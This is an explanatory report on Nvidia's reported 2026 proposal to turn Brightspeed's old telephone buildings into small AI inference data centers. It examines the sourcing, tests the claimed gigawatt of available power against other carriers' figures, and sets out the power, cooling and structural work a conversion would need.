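# Nvidia's reported proposal to turn Brightspeed telephone buildings into small AI data centers

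## What was reported in November 2026, and who is involved

On 5 November 2026, The Information's article *Nvidia's Workaround For Data Center Backlash* reported that the chip company Nvidia wanted to put AI servers into old telephone buildings. Nvidia had approached the investment firm Apollo Global Management about a network of small AI data centers that might stretch across 20 US states. The buildings belong to Brightspeed, a broadband company that Apollo backs and that was reportedly close to bankruptcy. As of 6 December 2026, the plan was still only a proposal, and no agreement had become public.

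The Information, a subscription news site, makes only the headline and opening lines of its article free to read, so most of what circulates about the plan comes from other outlets' summaries. The article has since gained a second headline, *Nvidia’s Answer to Data Center Backlash*, which names Apollo. The fullest summary is Ashraf's *Nvidia Eyes Apollo’s Struggling Telecom Sites To Sidestep Data Center Moratoriums*, written for the investors' site Stocktwits. udn's *輝達AI布局新招曝光！擬將舊電信機房改建為資料中心*, a short Chinese-language item based on Bloomberg's account, keeps some attributions that other outlets dropped.

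### The three companies

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and that most large AI models run on. It sells them, increasingly as complete machines, to cloud companies and AI developers, and generally leaves those customers to own the data centers. So someone other than Nvidia would probably have to buy the equipment for Brightspeed's buildings.

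Nvidia was interested in reusing old buildings before it approached Apollo. In April 2025 its chief data center engineer, Wade Vinson, told a trade conference that old mills, factories and shops already have grid connections, and that a disused mall could become an AI site in months, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA's Vision For AI Factories* (2025). By March 2026 Nvidia was making the same case to telecom companies. It proposed that they link their buildings into an "AI grid", a network of sites that share the work of running AI models. The proposal drew on an estimate, reported in TelecomTV's *Nvidia plots AI grids with operators, partners*, that telecom and similar network companies have about 100,000 small data centers worldwide, with enough spare power for more than 100 gigawatts of AI equipment over time. Brightspeed is a much weaker company than the early partners, which were large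 and solvent and included AT&T, Comcast and T-Mobile US.

Apollo is a private equity firm, which raises money from investors to buy companies. It agreed to buy Brightspeed in 2021. The Information's *Ai Data* page also lists it among Wall Street's largest private credit firms, which make loans outside the banking system. More recently, Apollo has become a large buyer of AI chips, as Campbell describes in *Apollo Is Vastly Outspending the Neoclouds on AI Chips*, so Nvidia was pitching to a firm it already knew as a customer.

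Brightspeed began as a set of local telephone networks that Lumen, a much larger telephone company, no longer wanted. POTs and PANs' *Troubles at Brightspeed* (2026), a post by the telecom consultant Doug Dawson, describes the purchase as rural copper lines that Lumen had neglected, in many places for years. Brightspeed has been replacing the copper with optical fiber, which carries far more data. In August 2024 it had 4,000 employees, a head office in Charlotte, North Carolina, and a network that could serve 6.5 million homes and businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Apollo’s Brightspeed Cuts Deal to Slash $1.1 Billion of Debt* (2024). Its fiber now passes more than 3 million locations in a 20-state territory, according to Converge Digest's *LandBridge, PowerBridge Target 2 GW Data Center in West Texas*. Brightspeed (2026) calls itself the country's third-largest builder of fiber broadband.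 The 20 states in The Information's report thus match Brightspeed's entire territory. Since nobody has reported a list of places, the states are best read as an outer limit on where AI sites could go.

The fiber construction left Brightspeed with heavy debts. The company replaced its chief executive, Michel Combes, on 2 November, two days before Nvidia's written proposal. His successor is Shawn O'Donnell, a telecom executive experienced in restructuring companies. Combes stayed on as chairman, as Keith (2026) reports in *Brightspeed Names Shawn O’Donnell CEO Amid Financial Uncertainty*.

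### Telephone buildings, racks and gigawatts

This kind of building is usually called a central office. In a traditional telephone network, a pair of copper wires runs from each home to a nearby central office, where switching equipment connects the call to another line or passes it to a more distant office. Electrical signals weaken as they travel along copper, so telephone companies needed many central offices close to their customers. They later added equipment for internet traffic to the same buildings. RCR Wireless' *The rise of the Neighborhood AI Factory* (2025), an opinion piece in favor of putting AI into these buildings, describes a typical one as low, windowless, built of brick and easy to drive past without noticing. The summaries of The Information's report describe Brightspeed's buildings only as housing equipment for voice and data traffic. That fits central offices, though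 some of the 130 may be other kinds of network buildings.

Nvidia would put racks in these buildings. A rack is a metal cabinet that holds computers, and for AI work those computers often operate together as a single machine. The model named in the report belongs to Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. Its NVL72 version contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera central processors, the general-purpose chips that send data to the GPUs and coordinate them.

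AI companies use such machines for two jobs, training and inference. Training produces a model. The developer runs large amounts of text or other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until its output improves. Thousands of GPUs have to exchange results continually during training, so developers prefer to keep them on one site. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. One request can often be handled within one rack, and racks in different towns can work independently, which makes it conceivable to spread inference across small, scattered buildings. Nvidia reportedly calls the Brightspeed sites an "inference network".

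The industry measures a data center's size by its electrical capacity, in megawatts or gigawatts. A megawatt is a million watts, about what 800 average American homes draw, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. For a single converted building, a few megawatts is ordinary and twenty is a lot. Commercial Observer's *There’s a New Proposition for Struggling U.S. Downtowns* (2026) describes a Minneapolis office building that sold for about eight times its assessed value after a developer raised its capacity from 2 megawatts to 21. Only the largest new campuses reach a gigawatt. The campus near Abilene, Texas, that Vinson cited as a model in 2025 had 200 megawatts in its first two buildings and a planned total of 1.2 gigawatts.

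Nvidia reportedly estimates that Brightspeed's buildings could draw about one gigawatt of power beyond what they already use. Nobody has reported how Nvidia arrived at this figure. Spread evenly over 130 buildings, it comes to 7.7 megawatts each, compared with roughly one megawatt per site in Nvidia's worldwide estimate for telecom companies.

### How the approach went

Nvidia first took the idea to executives at Apollo, on a date that no account gives. The executives asked Nvidia to write a plan for Brightspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants to repurpose over 130 old telco buildings*. Nvidia sent the plan on Wednesday 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Seeks Access to Brightspeed Sites for AI Data Centers* (2026). It also asked Brightspeed for more information and for access to several of the sites. The Information published its story the next day, so the report describes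 very early talks, before Brightspeed could have had much time to answer.

Nvidia's staff had talked to suppliers about starting work in the first quarter of 2027. The plan was to retrofit existing buildings, with Vera Rubin racks as the main equipment. Ashraf adds that it could include technology from Groq, an AI chip startup from which Nvidia took a license in 2025. The timetable is short, because the quarter begins eight weeks after the date of the written proposal and ends 21 weeks after it, and Nvidia was still asking to see the buildings on 4 November. EconoTimes notes that The Information gave no firm construction schedule. A first retrofit at one or two well-supplied sites could perhaps start in that quarter, but a program across many states seems unlikely so soon.

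Part of the proposal's appeal is political. Voters and candidates in the 3 November midterm elections had turned against new data centers, and refitting an old building takes fewer local approvals than constructing a new one.

### Who stands behind which claim

The summaries mix claims of quite different reliability. Some come from people familiar with the talks, and some are Nvidia's own figures or descriptions, which those people passed on. Others appear only in outlets' rewrites of the story, such as TechRadar's *Nvidia hits back at US data center gloom*.

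| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The plan concerns Brightspeed's buildings | Two people with direct knowledge, according to udn |
| Many of the buildings already have enough electrical capacity | People familiar with the matter, according to Ashraf |
| Nvidia pitched Apollo, wrote to Brightspeed, and asked for data and site visits | The Information's reporting, presumably from the same people |
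| Retrofits could start in the first quarter of 2027 | The Information's reporting on Nvidia's discussions with suppliers |
| The buildings have about one gigawatt of available power in total | Nvidia's estimate |
| The sites would form an "inference network" | Nvidia's description |
| Nvidia would convert all of the 130-odd buildings | Later coverage: the opening summary in TechRadar and the headline in Tom's Hardware |
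| The sites could deliver a gigawatt of "compute capacity", or more than 2,200 racks | Later coverage: Tom's Hardware |
| The buildings could give Apollo somewhere to put chips it has already ordered | Later coverage: speculation in Tom's Hardware |

The gigawatt figure needs the most care. Ashraf attributes it to people familiar with the matter, while udn, EconoTimes and Tom's Hardware all give it as Nvidia's estimate. Both can be right if those people were repeating what Nvidia had told Apollo or Brightspeed, but then their account is evidence only that Nvidia made the estimate, not that the power is available. Nvidia has an interest in a high number because it sells the chips, and it made the estimate before it had the site visits it was asking for. The claim that the power could support tens of billions of dollars' worth of Vera Rubin servers depends on the same estimate. So does the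 rack count in Tom's Hardware, which is missing from the other summaries and looks like the outlet's own calculation. The outlet's phrase "compute capacity" is also imprecise, because a gigawatt measures electrical power, some of which would go to cooling and other equipment.

Brightspeed operates 130 buildings with voice and data equipment inside, and Nvidia's power estimate covers all of them together. The retrofits that Nvidia discussed with suppliers concern only some of these buildings, according to udn, and Ashraf and EconoTimes both note that The Information did not report how many. The most common mistake in the coverage is to treat 130 as the number of planned conversions. TechRadar opens by saying that Nvidia wants to convert more than 130 properties, though it later says the number is uncertain. Tom's Hardware has 130 in its headline and "several" in its first sentence. If Nvidia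 converted 20 buildings, the project would have only the power of those 20, not the total in Nvidia's estimate.

Zac Smith is the only named person who comments on the buildings in any of these summaries. He runs Datum, which makes networking products for AI, and told The Information that old telecom buildings can provide unused power but sometimes cost more to run because their equipment is aging. He also described recent interest from cloud and AI companies, including Anthropic, in small pockets of power in existing buildings. Nothing suggests that Smith is involved in the Brightspeed talks. His remarks support the general idea but don't establish whether Brightspeed's buildings are suitable.

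### What nobody has reported

No account identifies a building or town, or gives the power available at any site, so outsiders cannot check the estimate against utility records or local zoning maps.

It is also unclear who would own the chips. Apollo could buy them and lease them out, a cloud company could bring its own, or Brightspeed could act purely as a landlord. The Information reportedly could not establish who would buy or lease them, and EconoTimes found no information on who would pay for the building work. There is no known customer either. Ashraf lists SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as potential users, since all of them are short of servers and power, but this is a guess about demand, and it is unclear whether Nvidia or Apollo has raised the plan with any of them.

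The reported details also leave out the terms, including whether Brightspeed would receive rent, a share of revenue or a sale price, and how long it would commit its buildings. The terms may matter most to a company in its position, but less has come out about them than about any other part of the proposal.

### Since 5 November

None of the summaries includes a comment from Nvidia, Apollo or Brightspeed. No news emerged over the next month of a deal, a denial or a completed site visit. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned on 23 November, when Nvidia announced that its board had reinstated him.

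Brightspeed could file for bankruptcy before the talks conclude. On 30 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing for a possible filing and had struggled to raise new money against its fiber network. Neenan (2026), in *Brightspeed Nearing Bankruptcy*, summarized that story on 2 November and wrote that the filing could come "next month", which could mean November or December depending on whether it is counted from the Journal's story or from the summary. On 19 November POTs and PANs still described Brightspeed as preparing for a potential bankruptcy and said Apollo was reportedly looking for more capital. As of 6 December no report of a filing had appeared.

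## Whether 130 telephone buildings could supply one gigawatt

Nvidia's estimate implies that the average Brightspeed building has 7.7 megawatts of spare power. That is about what 6,000 homes draw, and far more than other telephone companies have found in most of their central offices. If half the buildings had no spare power, the other 65 would need to average 15.4 megawatts to reach a gigawatt. If only 30 had any, they would need to average 33. Utilities might conceivably supply a gigawatt after years of upgrades, but the published evidence suggests that the power already available is a tenth of that or less.

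### What other companies found in their buildings

The closest comparison is Ziply Fiber, which took over old telephone networks in four northwestern states in 2020. It replaced copper with fiber, removed the old switches and began renting the emptied rooms to other companies. In BeBeez's *Copper to colo* (2025), a repost of a trade magazine feature, Ziply's head of networks, John van Oppen, said that four or five sites had more than 1 megawatt of spare power, 30 or 40 had 0.5 to 1 megawatt, and hundreds had 0.05 to 0.3 megawatts. On those figures, Ziply's best 130 buildings would have between 25 and 90 megawatts in total, with the upper figure assuming 5 megawatts at each of the five largest.

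Cogent, an internet carrier that acquired Sprint's old long-distance network, has larger sites. Barchart's *Cogent Communications Sees Data Center Sale Easing Debt Fears, Reviving Capital Returns*, an automated summary of a talk by the chief executive, Dave Schaeffer, gives 213 megawatts of incoming supply for 185 data centers, an average of 1.15 megawatts each. The 24 largest, which Cogent put up for sale, average about 4.5 megawatts. Lightwave's *Cogent wraps sale of 10 former Sprint Wireline data centers* gives a total of 53 megawatts for the first ten sold, as does Schaeffer. These figures include any power the sites already use. Cogent therefore has more buildings than the 130 Nvidia counted at Brightspeed, but only about a fifth of a gigawatt of supply.

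Verizon's numbers are much closer to Nvidia's. In January 2025 the head of its business division, Kyle Malady, told investors that many Verizon sites had 2 to 10 megawatts or more of usable power, according to BeBeez. At 2 to 10 megawatts each, 130 buildings would have between 260 megawatts and 1.3 gigawatts. But Malady was promoting a new AI service, and in the remarks quoted he didn't say how many sites he meant or define "usable". Verizon's territory also includes some of the country's largest cities. The places on Brightspeed's network page include a few mid-sized cities, such as Fayetteville, North Carolina, and some very small towns, such as Hardy, Arkansas (population under 1,000).

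### How much power the old telephone equipment used

The usual explanation for spare power in these buildings is that customers have given up their landlines. In Fierce Network's *Telcos have the perfect edge cloud infrastructure for AI up their sleeve*, an AT&T representative gives the example of a central office that AT&T built in the 1950s for 100,000 lines and that now serves 3,800.

Telephone lines never needed much electricity, though. Roth, Goldstein and Kleinman's *Energy Consumption by Commercial Office and Telecommunication Equipment* gives an average of 0.68 watts per analog line in 2000. At that rate, 100,000 lines use 68 kilowatts, less than a third of what one of Nvidia's new racks can draw. The supply to a building was well above this because it also had to cover cooling, internet equipment and room for growth. One Ziply building that peaked at 98,000 lines now has about 500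 kilowatts unused, or roughly 5 watts for each former line.

The Ziply figure allows a rough estimate for Brightspeed. The network could offer broadband to 6.7 million homes and 600,000 business buildings when Apollo bought it, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order and Declaratory Ruling* (2022), which approved the sale. If each address once had one telephone line, and retiring each line freed about 5 watts, Brightspeed would have about 37 megawatts of idle capacity, or 75 megawatts with two lines per address. At that rate, a gigawatt of idle capacity would require about 196 million retired lines, more than the 170 million analog lines that Roth and colleagues counted in the entire country.

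An earlier estimate put the electricity use of all US telephone central offices at 12 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 1.4 gigawatts. Nvidia's estimate implies that 130 buildings owned by one mostly rural company have spare power equal to nearly three quarters of that amount. This arithmetic is crude, and a few of the buildings may have had large computer rooms or factory-sized connections that a count of lines misses. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten for Nvidia's estimate to be right.

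### Whether the 130 are the larger buildings

Nvidia's figure is somewhat easier to believe if the 130 buildings are among Brightspeed's largest, as they probably are. Coverage of the plan doesn't include a total for the company's central offices, but 130 could hardly serve the whole network, because each would have to reach more than 50,000 homes over copper lines that work well for only a few miles. BeBeez repeats a 2015 report that North America could have as many as 30,000 central offices. Dividing the country's 170 million analog lines among them gives about 5,700 lines per office. At that ratio, Brightspeed would have roughly 1,300 offices, and the 130 would be about a tenth of them.

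Some of Brightspeed's buildings are large. The company has offered several for sale while planning to stay on as a tenant, and three Data Center Dynamics articles report floor areas. *Six Brightspeed Central Offices up for sale in Ohio* gives a range from just under 30,000 square feet to more than 90,000. *Brightspeed office and data center up for sale in Virginia's Charlottesville* gives 86,150 square feet for a building in Virginia, and *Brightspeed data center up for sale-leaseback in Arkansas* gives 44,650 for one in Russellville. It is unclear whether any of these buildings are among the 130.

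The Brightspeed buildings are in the middle of the size range for telecom buildings. AT&T sold and leased back 74 central offices that average about 176,000 square feet, based on the totals in CommercialSearch's *AT&T Signs $850M Sale-Leaseback With Reign Capital*. The 482 technical buildings that Cogent got from Sprint average only 3,300 square feet, and Cogent initially chose 45 of them to convert, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cogent to convert 45 Sprint switch sites into colo data centers*.

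The electrical connection therefore matters more than floor space. The ten sites that Cogent sold have about 205 watts of incoming supply per square foot, and at that density a 38,000-square-foot building could hold 7.7 megawatts. But a building's floor area is a poor guide to its electrical connection. The Charlottesville sales material advertised fully redundant generator power, but the specifications of the data center inside were not public.

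### What "available power" might mean

Nvidia could have reached a gigawatt by counting any of several things, and they differ enormously.

The rating of each building's electrical equipment is the easiest figure to collect without a visit. Engineers choose transformers and switchboards for the worst case, so ratings run well above real use. Roth and colleagues found that office and telecom equipment typically drew about a third of its rated power. The power the building still needs must also be subtracted from the rating. *UFC 3-520-01*, a US military design manual, describes the national electrical code's method for calculating that need. The engineer takes the highest demand over a year of records or, if there are none, meters the building for at least 30 days, then adds a quarter as a safety margin. A building with a 2-megawatt connection and a measured peak of 400 kilowatts would have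 1.5 megawatts left. Even the combined ratings are unlikely to reach a gigawatt, since 130 buildings with Cogent's average supply would have only 150 megawatts before subtracting their present use.

The utility's contracted supply is a better measure because the utility has agreed to deliver it. Ziply is starting with this kind of power, which it describes as already authorized but underused. Based on Ziply's figures, a portfolio like Brightspeed's might have tens of megawatts of it. If a telephone company has left capacity idle for decades, though, the utility may have come to rely on it for other customers, and the full contracted amount may not be available.

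"Available" could also refer to the spare capacity of the local grid. A substation lowers the voltage of the electricity reaching a town and sends it out along several distribution lines. Many American distribution lines run at about 12,500 volts and carry 400 to 600 amperes. Multiplying the voltage by the current and by 1.73 (the square root of three, because the line has three live wires) gives between 8.7 and 13 megawatts per line. So one average building in Nvidia's estimate would use most of the capacity of a line that already serves homes and shops. Lines at 25,000 or 35,000 volts can carry two or three times as much, and a site next to a substation could have its own line. But a small-town substation may have a total capacity of only 10 to 30 megawatts, with much of it in use on a hot afternoon.

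A gigawatt looks plausible only if Nvidia counted what utilities would grant after upgrades. Van Oppen said Ziply had looked at a couple of sites and could get them to 5 or 10 megawatts each without much trouble or expense. At that level, all 130 Brightspeed buildings would have between 650 megawatts and 1.3 gigawatts. That assumption is generous, since Ziply was describing two or so promising sites out of about 400 buildings. Relying on upgrades also fits poorly with the statement by people familiar with the matter that many of the buildings already have enough capacity, unless "enough" means enough for a few racks.

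### Asking a utility for more

A company that wants more power applies to the local utility, stating how much it will need and when. The utility's engineers add the new load to a computer model of the line and substation at their busiest hour. They check that no wire or transformer would overheat, that customers farther along the line would still get the right voltage, and that the fuses and breakers would still work. They usually also check whether the utility could still supply the area if a major piece of equipment failed. If the load passes, the utility offers a connection. If not, it designs the necessary upgrades and tells the customer what it must pay toward them.

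There is no standard timetable for adding power. If the existing line can carry the extra load, a request often takes a few weeks to a few months. A new line from the substation can take a year or more, and a larger substation can take several years, largely because of the wait for equipment. While the big campus near Abilene, Texas, was being built, an OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers had been so hard to get that the company almost considered assembling its own.

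Small sites have an advantage in getting power, because a request for a few megawatts usually stays with the local utility and needs no new transmission lines, the high-voltage lines that connect whole regions. Without new transmission lines, the grid operator could supply only eight of the Abilene campus's possible 20 buildings. Requests on that scale have overwhelmed parts of the system. In August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused nearly 50 gigawatts of them, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. However, Nvidia or its partner would have to make its small requests to many utilities in up to 20 states, and each answer would depend on the condition of one town's grid. Given the waits for new power, any retrofit in the first quarter of 2027 would probably have to use power that the building can already draw.

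### How many racks the power could run

The number of racks that a site can run follows from a short formula:

racks = site power ÷ (PUE × power per rack)

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a site's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.5, every watt of computing requires another half a watt, mostly for cooling. Schaeffer gave a figure of about 1.5 for the ten sites that Cogent sold, so it is a reasonable starting point for converted telecom buildings. New data centers designed for liquid-cooled racks can have a considerably lower PUE.

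Nvidia's technical documentation gives 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack at its highest power setting. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* gives about 230 kilowatts at that setting and 190 at a lower one. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a page from the server maker GIGABYTE, gives up to 240.

An average building in Nvidia's estimate has 7,692 kilowatts. At 340.5 kilowatts per rack (1.5 × 227), it could run 22 racks with 1,584 GPUs. The full gigawatt could run about 2,940 racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* supports a similar number. Supermicro builds these racks and sells them in groups of 16 designed for a total supply of 5 megawatts. That is 312.5 kilowatts per rack with everything included, or 3,200 racks per gigawatt.

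| Assumption | Racks in an average building | Racks with 1 gigawatt | Racks with a quarter of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE 1.2, racks at 190 kW | 33 | 4,390 | 1,100 |
| PUE 1.2, racks at 227 kW | 28 | 3,670 | 920 |
| Supermicro's design, 312.5 kW in total | 24 | 3,200 | 800 |
| PUE 1.5, racks at 227 kW | 22 | 2,940 | 730 |
| PUE 2.0, racks at 227 kW | 16 | 2,200 | 550 |

The last row matches the count of more than 2,200 racks in Tom's Hardware. That count implies about 455 kilowatts per rack, twice Nvidia's number, and the article doesn't explain the difference. The writer most likely allowed as much power for cooling and other overhead as for the computers (a PUE of 2), since 1,000,000 ÷ (2 × 227) is 2,203. A PUE of 2 is possible in an old building with inefficient cooling, but it is pessimistic for liquid-cooled machines. It also contradicts the article's phrase "compute capacity", because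 a gigawatt for the computers alone would run about 4,400 racks. The figure of 2,200 is best treated as a low estimate for a full gigawatt.

Nvidia would argue for a higher count. Its documentation describes 227 kilowatts as a planning limit that racks often stay below, and the company offers software that shifts unused power from one rack to another. Nvidia says this can run up to 40 percent more GPUs on the same power supply. The full gain depends on cooling the racks with water at 45°C, which is harder in hot weather, and much of Brightspeed's territory is in the South. A building with two or three racks also has little unused power to shift.

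Uncertainty about the gigawatt affects the estimate far more than any of these refinements. If only a quarter of that power exists, the middle estimate falls from 2,940 racks to about 730, with 53,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware reports that Apollo's deal with SpaceX covers 5,000 racks. The full gigawatt would power nearly 60 percent of that number, and a quarter of it about 15 percent.

The count drops further when the power is scattered in small amounts, because a site can't run part of a rack. A building with 300 kilowatts to spare can't run one rack at full power, which takes 340 kilowatts with a PUE of 1.5. A building with a megawatt can run two, with the rest unused. If Brightspeed's 130 buildings resembled Ziply's best 130, they could run between 40 and 150 racks in total, and most of the buildings could not run one at full power.

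## Converting a telephone building to hold AI servers

Even a telephone building with enough electricity would need a new power system and liquid cooling to run a single Vera Rubin rack. Whoever converted it could reuse the walls, strong floors, fiber and grid connection but would have to buy most of the rest. Work at a few buildings could begin in the first quarter of 2027, but the first racks would probably not run before the second half of that year.

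### What a central office contains

Telephone equipment runs on direct current (DC) at about 48 volts. Rectifiers convert the utility's alternating current (AC) to DC, which powers the equipment and charges rooms full of large lead-acid batteries. If the utility supply fails, the batteries take over instantly and a diesel generator usually starts soon afterward, which is why old landline telephones kept working in blackouts.

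Copper cables from the street and fiber to other towns enter through a vault, often in the basement. The copper wires then run to a distributing frame, a long rack where technicians connect each customer's pair of wires to the switching equipment.

AT&T's *Network Equipment Building System (NEBS) in New Buildings* (1983) set standard dimensions for the company's new central offices. It called for floors that could support 150 pounds per square foot, columns 20 feet apart, and 12.5 feet of clearance below the beams. Equipment stood 7 feet tall, with cables above it and air ducts above the cables. Most of Brightspeed's territory once belonged to telephone companies outside AT&T's Bell System, so its buildings may not follow this standard. The standard is still a reasonable guide to what engineers expected of a central office.

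### How fiber frees space and electricity

Every copper line needs its own place on the distributing frame. One fiber can serve dozens of homes, so the equipment that replaces a room of copper frames may fill only a few cabinets. Verizon has about 50 million square feet of central-office space and estimates that an all-fiber network would make 60 to 80 percent of it unnecessary, according to *Paying to Stand Still* (Fruits and Albrecht, 2026), a brief from a research center with some corporate funding. At that rate, switching to fiber would free at least 22,800 square feet in a 38,000-square-foot building, far more than a few dozen racks need.

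The electricity savings are smaller. Fruits and Albrecht calculate that AT&T saved 346 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 40 watts of continuous power, for each line it retired in 2024. Figures from the regional company Altafiber imply a saving of 166 kilowatt-hours, or about 19 watts. Both exceed the 5 watts per line at the Ziply building, perhaps because they include internet equipment and cooling. An office that moved 5,000 customers off copper would free between 95 and 200 kilowatts, less than one Vera Rubin rack needs with its cooling. If a million Brightspeed customers switched, the company would save 19 to 40 megawatts across its whole network.

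Brightspeed is less than halfway through this change from copper to fiber. Fiber reached 41 percent of the 7.3 million homes and businesses in its territory in early 2026, and the company's goal of 5 million would raise that to about 70 percent, according to Fierce Network's *Brightspeed CFO Jacky Wu says ‘convergence is real’*. These percentages include every home and business that could buy fiber, and many of those may still use copper.

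In most Brightspeed buildings, AI racks would have to share the premises with working telephone equipment. In 2024 Brightspeed was moving customers from copper to fiber or wireless one home at a time, usually after repeated faults, according to Fierce Network's *Brightspeed can replace copper with unique wireless technology*. This reduces repair bills but doesn't empty a building, because a switch with a hundred customers left needs much of the same space and power as it did with a thousand. Even Verizon had fully closed only 36 central offices after moving 4.5 million circuits to fiber.

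### Survey and removal

The site visits that Nvidia requested are the normal first step. Engineers would check the drawings against the building, measure its electrical load and find out which equipment still serves customers. The service Supermicro sells with its racks includes a site survey, design, installation and testing.

Next, crews would remove dead switches, frames and cable. Buildings from before the 1980s often contain asbestos in floor tiles, pipe insulation or fireproofing. Federal rules require an inspection before renovation, and safe removal can add weeks. Old lead-acid batteries contain sulfuric acid and need careful handling, though recyclers will buy them for the lead. The price of copper rose from $2.29 a pound in 2020 to nearly $6 in early 2026, so selling the scrap could cover part of the cost of clearing a room.

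The harder part is working around live telephone equipment, because a cut cable or concrete dust could interrupt service, including emergency calls. Crews would probably need to build a sealed wall between the equipment and the construction area before doing any heavy work.

### Power for the racks

The building provides its utility connection and perhaps a usable transformer. Its 48-volt system is of little use to the racks, even though their chips receive power at a similar voltage. GIGABYTE lists a 54-volt DC bus bar, a solid metal conductor, inside its version of the Vera Rubin rack, but that bar only carries power the height of a cabinet. Current equals power divided by voltage, so carrying 227 kilowatts across a building at 48 volts would take about 4,700 amps and an impractical amount of copper.

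Designers therefore bring power to the rack at a higher voltage. The electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric uses 480-volt AC in its Vera Rubin design, according to ITdaily's *Schneider Electric showcases reference blueprints for Vera Rubin AI racks*. At that voltage, the same rack needs about 273 amps on a three-phase supply. Power shelves inside the rack then convert the AC to 54-volt DC.

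Whoever converts a building would usually have to buy a transformer with a 480-volt output, switchgear to divide and protect the supply, and heavy cables to the racks. The wiring also needs capacity beyond the normal load. The server maker HPE gives a normal load of 132 kilowatts for its version of Nvidia's previous NVL72 rack, the GB300, but suggests that data centers install enough distribution capacity for 192 kilowatts. AI chips often work in sync, so their power use can jump suddenly. Nvidia has added capacitors to the Vera Rubin rack to soften those jumps.

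This equipment may suit only one generation of machines. Nvidia plans to power its next rack design, Kyber, with 800-volt DC and to put 576 GPUs in it by 2027. A building that switched from Vera Rubin to Kyber could keep its grid connection and perhaps its transformer, but would need new power conversion equipment. Adding racks of Groq chips should be easier, because Nvidia builds them to the same power, cooling and mechanical limits as its other current racks.

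### Liquid cooling

Old central-office cooling is far too weak for these machines. AT&T designed its more powerful system, which used chilled water and fans near the equipment, for 25 to 100 watts per square foot. At the upper limit, it could remove 40 kilowatts of heat from a standard 400-square-foot section of floor. A Vera Rubin rack produces 227 kilowatts from a footprint of less than 8 square feet.

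Cooling built for telephone switches may be enough for a few ordinary servers, but not for an NVL72. An opinion piece in RCR Wireless asserts that such cooling can keep AI hardware at the right temperature. In a Siemens announcement, however, an executive at nVent says Vera Rubin racks are well beyond what traditional air cooling can support. nVent sells liquid cooling, so it has a commercial interest in that view, but the arithmetic supports it.

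In liquid cooling, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and picks up their heat. A coolant distribution unit then transfers the heat to a separate water loop that runs to coolers outside. If the coolant warms by 10°C as it crosses the rack, removing 227 kilowatts of heat requires a flow of about 86 gallons a minute. A telephone building has no comparable equipment, except perhaps some chilled-water pipes, so whoever converts it has to buy the distribution units, pumps, pipes and outdoor coolers.

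The new racks are easier to cool than their power use suggests, because Nvidia designed them to accept liquid at 45°C (113°F), which is hotter than outdoor air almost anywhere in the United States. Dry coolers, which work like large car radiators, can therefore cool the liquid much of the time without refrigeration. Cooling this way is harder on hot days. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a distribution unit that needs a 4°C difference between its two loops. For the unit to deliver coolant at 45°C, the outdoor equipment must return water at 41°C, only 3°C above the air temperature on a 38°C (100°F) afternoon. Southern sites would need very large coolers, water sprays or some refrigeration.

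Liquid cooling also removes heat that the old air conditioning might have handled. The previous generation released about 10 percent of its heat into the room, or 13.5 kilowatts per rack, according to Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*. Vera Rubin racks are entirely liquid-cooled, so the room air has to cool only the supporting equipment. Supermicro also offers a cabinet that transfers heat from the liquid to the room's air. This avoids some plumbing, but a telephone building's air conditioning would then have to remove more heat than it can handle.

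### Floors, doors and ceilings

The floor is the old building's best feature, though it is weaker than a modern data center's. STRUCTURE magazine's *Design Parameters for Data Center Facilities* reports that US military rules require 150 pounds per square foot for telephone exchange rooms, while the recommendation for data centers is 350. The new rack weighs about 4,000 pounds, according to Hashrate Index. HPE lists a similar weight, 4,161 pounds, for a related Nvidia machine in the same type of rack. The previous NVL72 weighed 3,300 pounds.

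| | AT&T's 1983 building standard | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 7 feet for equipment | About 7.5 feet |
| Weight on the floor | 150 pounds per square foot in total | About 516 pounds per square foot on its own footprint |
| Heat | Up to 100 watts per square foot | About 29,000 watts per square foot on its own footprint |
| Power supply | DC, normally 48 volts | 480 volts AC, converted to 54 volts DC inside |

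The weight comparison overstates the problem because engineers average a cabinet's weight over some of the space around it. TechTarget's *Data center design standards for cabinet and floor loading* includes half the aisle in front and half the aisle behind. With 4-foot aisles, a Vera Rubin rack comes to about 256 pounds per square foot, still well over the limit. But a small site doesn't need tight rows. AT&T set aside 115 of its 150 pounds per square foot for equipment, so a rack with 35 square feet to itself would meet the standard. At that spacing, a 400-square-foot section could support 11 racks, though an engineer would still have to check the slab directly beneath each one.

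A ground floor resting on soil can usually hold more weight than an upper floor, so AT&T put its heaviest electrical equipment there. On an upper floor, builders might need to add a steel frame to spread the load, or beams to support the floor from below. Adding beams is difficult if the room below contains working telephone switches.

Getting a rack into the building could be the more awkward problem. AT&T's equipment arrived in crates lying on their sides, and workers hoisted it upright indoors. AI racks generally arrive upright with their equipment installed. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, advises data centers to check floor limits for racks being moved as well as for stationary ones. A 7.5-foot rack might not fit through an old door, and it would reach into the space AT&T reserved for cables. Some buildings would need a wider entrance, a stronger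 ramp or new cable routes.

### Backup power, fire protection and security

Existing generators are probably too small. Under AT&T's 1983 standard, a generator of 100 kilowatts or more was classed as "megawatt-size" and might need a stronger floor. One Vera Rubin rack with its cooling needs more than 300 kilowatts. The telephone batteries cannot provide much backup power for the servers, because the telephone company must keep them in reserve for its own service.

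The operator could save money by limiting backup power. If another site can take over requests during an outage, a building may need only enough battery power to shut its racks down safely. If customers want each site to run through a blackout, the operator must buy generators, fuel tanks and larger batteries. That choice could determine whether some smaller buildings are worth converting.

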